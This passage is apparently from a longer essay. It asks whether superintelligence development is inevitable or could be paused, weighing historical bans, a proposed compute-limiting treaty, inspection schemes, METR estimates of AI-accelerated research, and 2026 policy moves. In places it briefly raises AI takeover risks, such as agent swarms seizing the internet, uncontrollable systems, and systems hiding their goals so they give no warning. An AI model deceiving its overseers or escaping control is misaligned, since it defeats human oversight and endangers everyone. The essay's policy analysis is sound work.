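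### A stream running into a valley

Technological determinism is the view that physical and economic conditions, rather than anyone's choices, determine which technologies people develop and roughly when. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

The argument that useful technologies cannot be stopped begins with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method of smelting aluminum that the industry still uses. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephone designs. The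 sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that the discoveries only one person made were the ones that needed explaining. AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Societies that had no contact with one another also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had developed separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs too had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, money, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so different societies end up with the same one.

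Some countries have turned away from nuclear power, which is an obvious objection to the claim that useful technologies cannot be stopped. Barnett and colleagues reply that a technology is easy to restrict when something else does the job almost as well and almost as cheaply, as coal and gas do. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They say governments may manage to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but can't forgo it.

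Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that competition between societies drives the adoption of useful technologies. He repeated the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. In his account, a society can ignore a new technology, but if a rival adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first society must eventually copy it or lose resources to the rival. Over time, most of the societies that remain are ones that adopted the technology, even if few people in them wanted it. Dafoe says that technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

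A little arithmetic shows why this is hard to resist. Suppose that 200 countries could develop a technology and that each has only a 1% chance of deciding to. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

and competition then puts pressure on the other 199. If only two countries are able to develop it, the chance is about 2%.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japanese gunsmiths kept making old-fashioned matchlocks in smaller numbers, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says that Japan forgot how to make firearms, but the country did fall far behind the West. This lasted for more than 200 years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships in 1853, fired his cannon as a demonstration and told the Japanese to open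 their ports. Within 15 years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which he proposed in *The Future of Humanity* and other works, concerns a much longer period. According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development efforts continue. The conjecture gives no dates, and its condition might not hold, for example if humans went extinct. Someone can therefore accept it and still think, as Bostrom does, that the order in which technologies arrive matters.

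### What simultaneous invention shows

Different people often invent the same thing independently, so few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminum, because Héroult had found the same method. By the same reasoning, one engineer can't stop AI by refusing to work on it. But Hall and Héroult both lived in countries where their work was legal and could make them rich, so their example isn't evidence of what inventors do when governments forbid the work and monitor the materials it requires.

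The example of GPT-4 has the same weakness. Dafoe thinks AI breakthroughs come when computing power gets cheap enough, because any PhD student can then experiment with the ideas. But computing power became cheap partly because people chose to spend money on it. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* lists other choices that brought AI forward. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. Drago has a commercial interest too, because his start-up builds AI that is supposed to help workers instead of replacing them.

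Some inventions also come very late. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). People had been weaving for about 5,000 years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanized sawmills because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

Isolated societies also converged less closely than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations arrived at, but Drago points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart, but Drago replies that they could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Determinists can answer that Europeans eventually brought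 carts, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts, though the Americas had by then gone without them for thousands of years.

### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues cite the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption as technologies that governments tried and failed to control. In each case the government wanted the technology for itself and tried to limit what other people did with it.

Catholic rulers in the 15th and 16th centuries licensed printers and censored books, but they couldn't stop the spread of Protestantism. They found the press useful too and weren't trying to get rid of it. The Ottoman government didn't license a Muslim-run press to print in Turkish until 1727, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's press, though historians disagree about whether a ban or weak demand explains the delay.

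Britain banned exports of textile machinery from the 18th century until 1843, but smugglers took designs abroad and skilled workers emigrated with them memorized. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 and had machines running in Rhode Island the following year, about two decades after Richard Arkwright patented the original design.

In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials read coded messages. The government investigated Phil Zimmermann, the best-known developer of encryption software, for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. The policy collapsed within about five years, partly because anyone could copy encryption software over the internet, and partly because businesses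 needed it to sell things online.

These failures show how hard it is to keep others from copying something that already works, especially when copying is cheap. It is sometimes possible, as when China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners paid enormous sums for silk. A ban on superintelligence would aim to keep anyone from building it in the first place, when there would be no working design to smuggle. The ban would lose this advantage as soon as one group succeeded, and it would already be too late if superintelligence is as dangerous as some people fear.

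### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear weapons should be the determinists' best case, since nothing else is nearly as powerful. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries developed them and kept stockpiling them. Yet Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine.

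The programmer Fernando Borretti notes in *On Inevitability* (2026) that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons. He thinks it would have been far easier to argue then that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable than it is to argue the same about superintelligence now. Even North Korea managed to build a bomb, whereas only the United States and China are racing to build the most advanced AI.

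Many of the countries that gave up the bomb could rely on American protection, which supports the claim that restraint works when there is a substitute. The United States built the first bomb during a world war, partly because it feared that Germany would build one first, and efforts to limit the bomb's spread began only afterwards. The nuclear record suggests that governments can confine a decisive technology to a few countries for 80 years, but not that they can prevent its development.

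Nuclear power is a different kind of case, because the people who restricted it were giving up a benefit. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where somebody expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three such cases. Italy banned nuclear power. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Some countries lose tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year because of their restrictions, since the alternatives are dirtier.

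The restrictions also held back the technology itself. Until about 1970, nuclear plants got cheaper as engineers built more of them, as usually happens with a new product. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. Engineers had fewer chances to learn, so costs stayed high, and high costs discouraged further building. A society can therefore slow a technology for decades by limiting how people use it, without banning research. Korzekwa is unsure this would work for AI, since developers might make dangerous progress while releasing very little.

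He also points out that the comparison is limited, because building half as many nuclear plants roughly halves a country's risk, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, even restrictions as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

### Weapons, clones and mirror life

The bans on biological weapons, which Joy admired, were easiest for countries that already had nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. The United States lost little military power when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted them enough to run a secret program for about 20 years after the 1972 treaty. So the ban worked where demand was weak but failed where a state wanted the weapons and nobody could inspect its laboratories.

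Human cloning is a better counterexample, and Barnett and colleagues say that it "appears to be a genuine" one. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person since. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, so one generation of restraint is relatively weak evidence that useful technologies can be stopped. They have a point, because a government that cloned its best mathematicians might gain a lot, but it would have to wait over 20 years for the clones to grow up, and they might not choose to become mathematicians.

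Still, the debate is about a delay of roughly one generation. Most people who want a pause would be very pleased if governments could hold back superintelligence for as long as they have held back cloning.

The newest case is mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward making mirror cells, recommended in the journal Science that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They warned that immune systems might not recognize such bacteria, and that the organisms that normally eat bacteria might not be able to digest them, so they could spread through people, animals and crops.

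It is too early to count the warning about mirror bacteria as a success. The scientists thought these bacteria were at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to give up something they could already make. Chemists can also make mirror-image drugs one molecule at a time, as a substitute for using living cells. The warning shows that researchers can recognize a danger and speak out against their own project before anyone has completed it. But many governments and companies are relying on AI for power or profits, whereas none were relying on mirror bacteria.

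### Who would have gained?

Korzekwa's other two cases involve larger sums. One is a form of geoengineering, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research into it, and opponents cite the lack of research as a reason not to try it. The other is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks they might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but medical ethics boards rarely allow them.

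Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show real resistance to temptation is that it isn't clear who would have profited. Everyone would share the benefits of a cooler planet, so no company could charge for them. A drug company might not have sold many more doses by getting its vaccine approved a month sooner. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture, and AI companies already charge for their products.

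I think the determinists' best point about the historical record is that when people have given up something worth trillions, the gains were usually spread so thinly that nobody had much reason to fight for them. AI companies and their investors, by contrast, would lose a great deal from a ban and have the money to oppose one.

Taboos can also end suddenly. For years, few scientists published on cooling the planet. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on the idea, and within two years the number of papers on the topic had grown more than 20-fold. A few respected researchers can keep a subject off limits until one of them publishes on it. Such a taboo would no longer be easy to establish for AI, because many thousands of people have built careers on it.

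### The technologies nobody remembers

Maas argues that we underestimate how often people hold back from building a technology. We remember new weapons and failed treaties, but an abandoned plan may be recorded only in a footnote, or not at all. For example, Edward Teller planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but few people know about it because nobody built it.

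The effect could be large. Suppose people have seriously considered 100 powerful technologies, built 60 and given up 40. If we remember all 60 that were built but only four of the 40 that were given up, we would conclude that people hold back about 6% of the time (four cases in 64), when the true figure is 40%.

Lists of cases of restraint have the opposite problem, because people who want to find examples may include technologies that nobody badly wanted. Maas lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. Teller's bomb would have been far larger than any military target required. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

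Maas accepts that motives for restraint are often hard to establish. In some cases officials thought that the technology wouldn't work or would cost too much, and in others they were fighting over budgets. But he finds a few cases in which safety concerns, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected.

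He also warns against applying it too hopefully to AI. Past projects were easier to drop when they took a long time, promised nothing useful along the way and belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked them. AI lacks most of these features. The public's attitude may be changing, since most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. However, public disapproval does not always lead to a ban.

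Drago's more basic complaint is that the determinists' claim can't be tested. They can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology people gave up didn't. This is too harsh, because Barnett and colleagues commit themselves in advance about AI, and a lasting ban on AI that could replace human workers would prove them wrong. But they have narrowed their claim from technology in general to technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages and have no substitute. Nuclear weapons are almost the only clear past test of this narrower claim, and the result was mixed.

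### From "eventually" to "soon"

Even if determinists are right that superintelligence will be built eventually, it doesn't follow that we should build it today, just as the fact that a person will die someday is no reason for them to die now. Borretti notes that almost anything will happen if we wait long enough, including human extinction. He suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". Calling superintelligence "10-inevitable" means that nobody can keep it from arriving within ten years, a claim that needs much more evidence than one about the next million years.

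Suppose that governments ban superintelligence and that the ban has the same small chance of collapsing every year. It will certainly collapse in the end, just as the determinists predict. But it could last a long time first:

| Yearly chance that the ban collapses | Chance it lasts 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
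| 10% | 35% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

Even if every barrier eventually gives way, history doesn't show which row of the table is right, because barriers have lasted for very different lengths of time. The fight over encryption lasted about five years, and Japan's restrictions on firearms lasted more than 200. The case for a pause depends on which of these a ban on superintelligence would more closely resemble. That is determined by facts about AI, such as how many groups can build it and how easily others can detect them.

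Barnett and colleagues write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and that delaying or regulating a powerful technology may be possible. Most people who want to slow AI are asking for a delay, so the determinists agree that they might get what they want.

### From "eventually" to "in this form"

Convergence on a general type of technology leaves many details open. Barnett and colleagues give the example of the eye, which vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. Both ended up with a lens, an iris and a retina, but the wiring differs in an important way. The nerve fibers in vertebrate eyes run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while an octopus's fibers run behind the retina and leave none.

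Some details of a superintelligence could decide whether people survive. Two systems might be equally capable and profitable at first, and differ only in whether their goals include human welfare. Even if a law of history guaranteed that such capable systems would be built, it would not determine their goals. Competition may favor the wrong goals if safer systems take longer to build, but that would give people a reason to change the conditions under which companies compete.

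Even if a technology is inevitable, how it arrives still matters. *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts a good deal of technological determinism, compares AI to the end of the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose its larger colonies eventually, but they left in very different ways. The United States fought a war, Canada and Australia gradually became self-governing, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who knew in 1900 that India would become independent would still have had good reason to care how it happened.

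Drago thinks people can also change the direction of technology by creating substitutes. For a long time, solar power couldn't compete with coal. Governments subsidized it anyway, manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply, and now it can. If, as determinists say, people find it easier to give up a technology that has a good substitute, then those who fear superintelligence should try to build substitutes for it. Drago suggests AI that assists people in their work, and powerful systems for narrow tasks, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If such systems could find new drugs, patients would have less reason to want superintelligence quickly.

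Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he considers this kind of steering very important but seriously doubts whether it can be done. Somebody has to find two workable paths and foresee the consequences of each, and people are bad at that. A substitute also has to satisfy the people who want the original. Narrow systems might satisfy many doctors, but not a general who thinks superintelligence would win any war, or an investor who wants to replace every worker.

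### Whether competition has to continue

Dafoe's mechanism depends on competition between separate societies, and it weakens when they cooperate. He says that military competition has declined a lot in modern times. When Perry sailed to Japan, no international body could inspect a country's weapons, but inspectors now visit nuclear sites around the world. If people keep getting better at making and enforcing agreements, they may eventually be able to turn down a technology that no earlier society could have resisted. AI might help, for example by checking whether countries keep their promises.

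Governments' ability to coordinate may improve too late to stop superintelligence. They took generations to build today's institutions, which often work badly, and superintelligence may be only a few years away. This possibility is another reason to want a delay, since each year would let institutions improve, but getting a delay already requires a fair amount of coordination.

Competition also favors only technologies that make their owners stronger. Steamships and cannon did this for the United States. A superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its builders along with everyone else, so a country would gain nothing by building it first. Borretti argues that if Americans can understand this, so can the Chinese, and neither country wants to destroy itself.

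Determinists can reasonably answer that leaders act on what they believe. If a president thinks the system will probably obey, and fears that a rival will build it anyway, the race continues. Building superintelligence also doesn't require one big decision. Each company only has to make next year's model somewhat better than this year's, and it can sell every model along the way. The atomic bomb project had nothing to sell before it succeeded, so a government could have ended it with a single order. This gradual, profitable path makes AI harder to stop than most technologies in the historical record. But if leaders' beliefs drive the race, better evidence of danger could slow it, so physics and economics alone don't determine the outcome.

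### What a century's delay would be worth

Suppose the determinists are right that superintelligence can't be stopped, and governments can delay it by 100 years at most. Suppose also that it will kill everyone when it comes, as the most pessimistic people predict. Almost all of the eight billion people alive today would still live out their lives, and at the current rate about 13 billion more would be born before the end. The delay would therefore be worthwhile even though it couldn't prevent the outcome, just as medicine is worthwhile although it only postpones death.

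If disaster isn't certain, the delay could also make the outcome better. Return to the example in which launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction and other dangers add 0.1% a year. After a century, humanity's chance of surviving is

e^(−0.1) × (1 − p)

where p is the risk that remains at launch. If safety research lowers the risk continuously at 10% a year, that chance is about 90%, compared with 80% for a launch today. If it lowers the risk at only 1% a year, the chance is 84%. A century's delay makes survival more likely as long as it brings the risk of the launch below about 12%. It isn't the best delay in the faster case, since 30 years would give 96%, but it is still much better than none.

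A century's delay hardly matters on the impersonal view, but it could be a disaster for people alive today. Almost none of them would live to see superintelligence launched, so unless medicine found other ways to extend life, they would lose the 1,120 years they get in Bostrom's model if developers launch now. For a sick person who hopes that superintelligence will cure her, a century's delay would be about as bad as a permanent ban. But her objection assumes that the technology can be delayed, so it doesn't support the claim that useful technologies cannot be stopped.

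## Whether AI development could be slowed or stopped now

Whether anyone could slow or stop AI development now depends on whether others can withhold the inputs developers need to improve AI, or check how developers use them. Some of these inputs are scarce and bulky, while others are information that can be stored in a file or remembered.

### What someone would have to control

Developers make AI more capable by using more computing power and finding better algorithms, the methods for training and running a system. The computing power comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the system.

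| What | How concentrated it is | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Very: a few companies make nearly all of them | Track new chips from the factory and search for old ones |
| Data centers | Fairly: frontier training takes thousands of chips | Monitor electricity use and send inspectors |
| Algorithms | Ideas spread easily, but few people can improve them | Interview researchers and protect whistleblowers |
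| Published weights | Not at all | Nobody can find every copy |

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. Most of the best ones come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But companies have already bought many chips, and a government that tracked only new ones would miss these. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would still be enough to train a powerful model.

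Inspectors enforcing limits on AI development would need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are, because training a new model may be harmful even if running an existing one is not. Engineers hope to build tamper-resistant devices into chips that would report whether a chip is training a model or running one, but for now inspectors would need regular access to the data centers.

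### A treaty to halt the race

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how governments could combine these controls. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Their treaty would work as follows:

1. The United States and China form a coalition and run its executive council. They draw in other countries with offers of security and access to AI, or with sanctions if necessary.
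2. Member governments find existing chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody else may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Governments ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
4. Governments also ban research that would lead toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars continues.
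5. Members refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. If a country works toward superintelligence anyway, they start with diplomacy and sanctions and can go on to disrupt the project.
6. The halt lasts until researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and broadly agree that their methods work, which could take decades.

The treaty would limit training to about 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train better ones in the same way.

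The ban on research is the most controversial part, and some arithmetic explains why Scher and colleagues include it. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the time that 16 of them would need to reach the limit is

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

A small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat at first. But better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the same 16 chips could do in 27 days what would take them two years today. With a factor of nine each year, they could do it in one day. As algorithms improved, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including the ones people have at home.

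Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so it may be possible to keep track of them. Doing so would still seriously restrict scientists who had done nothing wrong. The treaty would also prevent many useful applications of AI and require the United States to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information, and adding stricter controls as support grows.

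### Reasons to think it can't be done

The United States could not achieve much by stopping AI development on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the strongest American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December.

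This is good evidence against a national pause but weaker evidence against a joint one. Chinese companies also need large numbers of chips, so a halt that China enforced would stop them too. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so they want other countries to join. But no agreement could recall models that companies have already published.

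The other main difficulty is that AI now speeds up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

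These numbers are uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

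In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that, on a naive extrapolation, AI will fully automate its own improvement in less than a year. If this estimate is roughly right, governments have less time than they thought. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though this finding falls well short of a prediction of full automation.

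The finding also affects what a treaty would have to cover. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, so much of it might continue even if a treaty limited the size of training runs. But AI systems that do research run on chips, unlike human researchers, so the more of the research they do, the more of it inspectors could stop by controlling data centers.

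That would require them to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can do much of its own research, because controls on running models would be more intrusive. AI may be close to that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

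### Reasons to think it can

Very few people would have to agree to slow AI development. When Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, the heads of his main American rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quickly backed him, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Amodei had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

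Companies often say they can't slow down because their rivals won't. If all the rivals say they would rather go slower, a government that made everyone slow down at once would be giving them what they say they want. But agreeing with an essay commits a company to little. METR's team stayed at Anthropic until late October and still estimated the pace at about twice the old one, although a decision made in September might take months to affect the results. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

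Governments have nevertheless begun to act. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". The accord's commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the White House set deadlines for some of them (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

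The accord doesn't call for slowing AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The commitments are voluntary so far, though the White House was considering whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

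The accord does show how concentrated the industry is. The leaders of most American frontier AI development and the main seller of AI chips fit around one table. Outside auditors could also help a government enforce a pause later, because it would need people who knew what was happening inside the companies. The audits will provide that knowledge only if the auditors are allowed to see enough, and METR's experience with redactions isn't encouraging.

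The US National Security Agency made a more direct request for restraint. In early December, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had reported to the government. On December 5, they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

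This case shows that a government can single out one dangerous line of AI research within a general technology and get companies to limit who sees the results. It doesn't show that companies would stop the research, let alone stop making their models more capable. The agency also had an ordinary security reason to ask, since secret communications depend on cryptography. It might not do the same over a risk of AI takeover. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing this research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Any pause that only American companies observed would face the same problem.

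Britain wants to start with an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a suitable place to begin because it includes both the United States and China. But the compact is only a proposal, and the announced subjects don't include limiting training or counting chips. A country could agree that humans must stay in control and still race to build a system nobody can control, if its leaders believed they could control it.

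### How a pause could do harm

Even if AI development could be paused, doing so might be a mistake. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Most of them fall into five groups.

If careful companies stop developing AI, the work might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. This is a strong objection to a pause in one country, but a weaker one to a treaty that covers most of the world's chips, because a researcher who moves abroad can take ideas along but not a data center. Even with such a treaty, a few countries might refuse to join, and they would be the ones least likely to be careful.

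AI development might also continue in secret. A government could exempt its armed forces from a ban, which would shift AI toward destructive uses and away from public scrutiny. Countries might cheat on a treaty, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. Inspections would help most if a secret project took a long time. If inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering a project each month, a two-year project would have about an 8% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.9²⁴), while a six-month project would have about a 53% chance. A treaty signed while AI is still slow and expensive to build would therefore be easier to enforce than one signed later. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk of somebody else's secret project against the risk of ending the halt.

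Hardware and algorithms could build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and algorithms kept improving by a factor of three, then after five years developers would have

(2 × 3)⁵ ≈ 7,800

times as much effective computing power as when they stopped. They would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems along the way. If governments had halted research on algorithms too, the jump would be 2⁵, or 32-fold. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would do this, but it lets factories keep making chips, so it leaves part of the problem. Governments could reduce the rest by raising the limit on training in steps instead of removing it all at once.

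The most serious harm on Bostrom's list is a coercive state. Enforcing a pause takes a strong control apparatus, which could push the world toward totalitarianism. The pause might also never end, because under a tightly enforced global regime nobody could keep developing AI and show that it was safe. Bostrom imagines officials who think "not today" each time the launch date arrives.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to someone who expects such a system soon, but the monitoring could still do harm. A government could misuse a power to track researchers whether or not the danger from AI was real. Inspecting data centers threatens ordinary people much less than policing research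 or home computers does. A treaty could also expire on a fixed date unless its members voted to renew it, so those who wanted to continue the halt would have to argue for it again.

Finally, people who call for a pause could lose credibility. If a pause comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that is needed. If nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing the warnings. Those who warn can limit the damage by stating in advance what they expect, when they expect it, and how likely they think it is. A year without catastrophe doesn't refute someone who put that year's risk at 10%. Many listeners will think it does, but waiting to warn them until the danger is obvious could leave no time to act.

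Bostrom also worries that campaigning for a pause will intensify geopolitical competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance. But by late 2026 the American president was already saying that whoever wins AI wins, so a campaign could add little to the attention AI was getting.

Bostrom prefers short pauses to long ones. The leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, which requires no new authority. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, their governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. Such a suspension would avoid most of the harms on his list, because nobody would have to find every chip or supervise every researcher, and little hardware would build up in a few months. But it would help only if a few months were enough to make the next system much safer.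 Someone who thinks alignment will take decades needs something closer to the full treaty.

### Waiting for an accident

Even a well-designed treaty needs governments that want to sign it. One way to persuade them is to use an AI accident to push for a ban, which Cappelen and colleagues call "accident leveraging" in *AI Survival Stories*. Besides alarming the public, an accident might help rival countries agree on a ban by making it obvious when to act and which capability to prohibit.

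Whether an accident leads to a ban depends on more than the number of deaths. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but helped to turn Americans against nuclear power, while cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and if engineers couldn't have prevented it with a small change. Larger accidents are also more likely to lead to a ban, but they are rarer. If a small accident is 90% likely and has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, and a large one is 1% likely and has a 90% chance, the overall chance of a ban from each is only 0.9%.

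In their reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that this will work. Companies that profit from AI will describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one may come too late. Systems that hide their goals may also give no warning.

The moral objection is that the strategy seems to make people's deaths useful. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the chance of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to be ready to use an accident if one happens, and that they never proposed causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense.

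That is clearly permissible. Safety campaigners have always used disasters to argue for better laws, and nobody thinks they wanted the disasters. But *AI Survival Stories* goes further, suggesting that people who take this strategy seriously may have reason to prefer rules that punish companies after an accident to licenses required before release, partly because licenses are more likely to prevent the accident. Someone who chose the weaker rule for that reason would be counting on people to die. The reply's defense covers preparing for accidents but not this choice.

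### Waiting for mass unemployment

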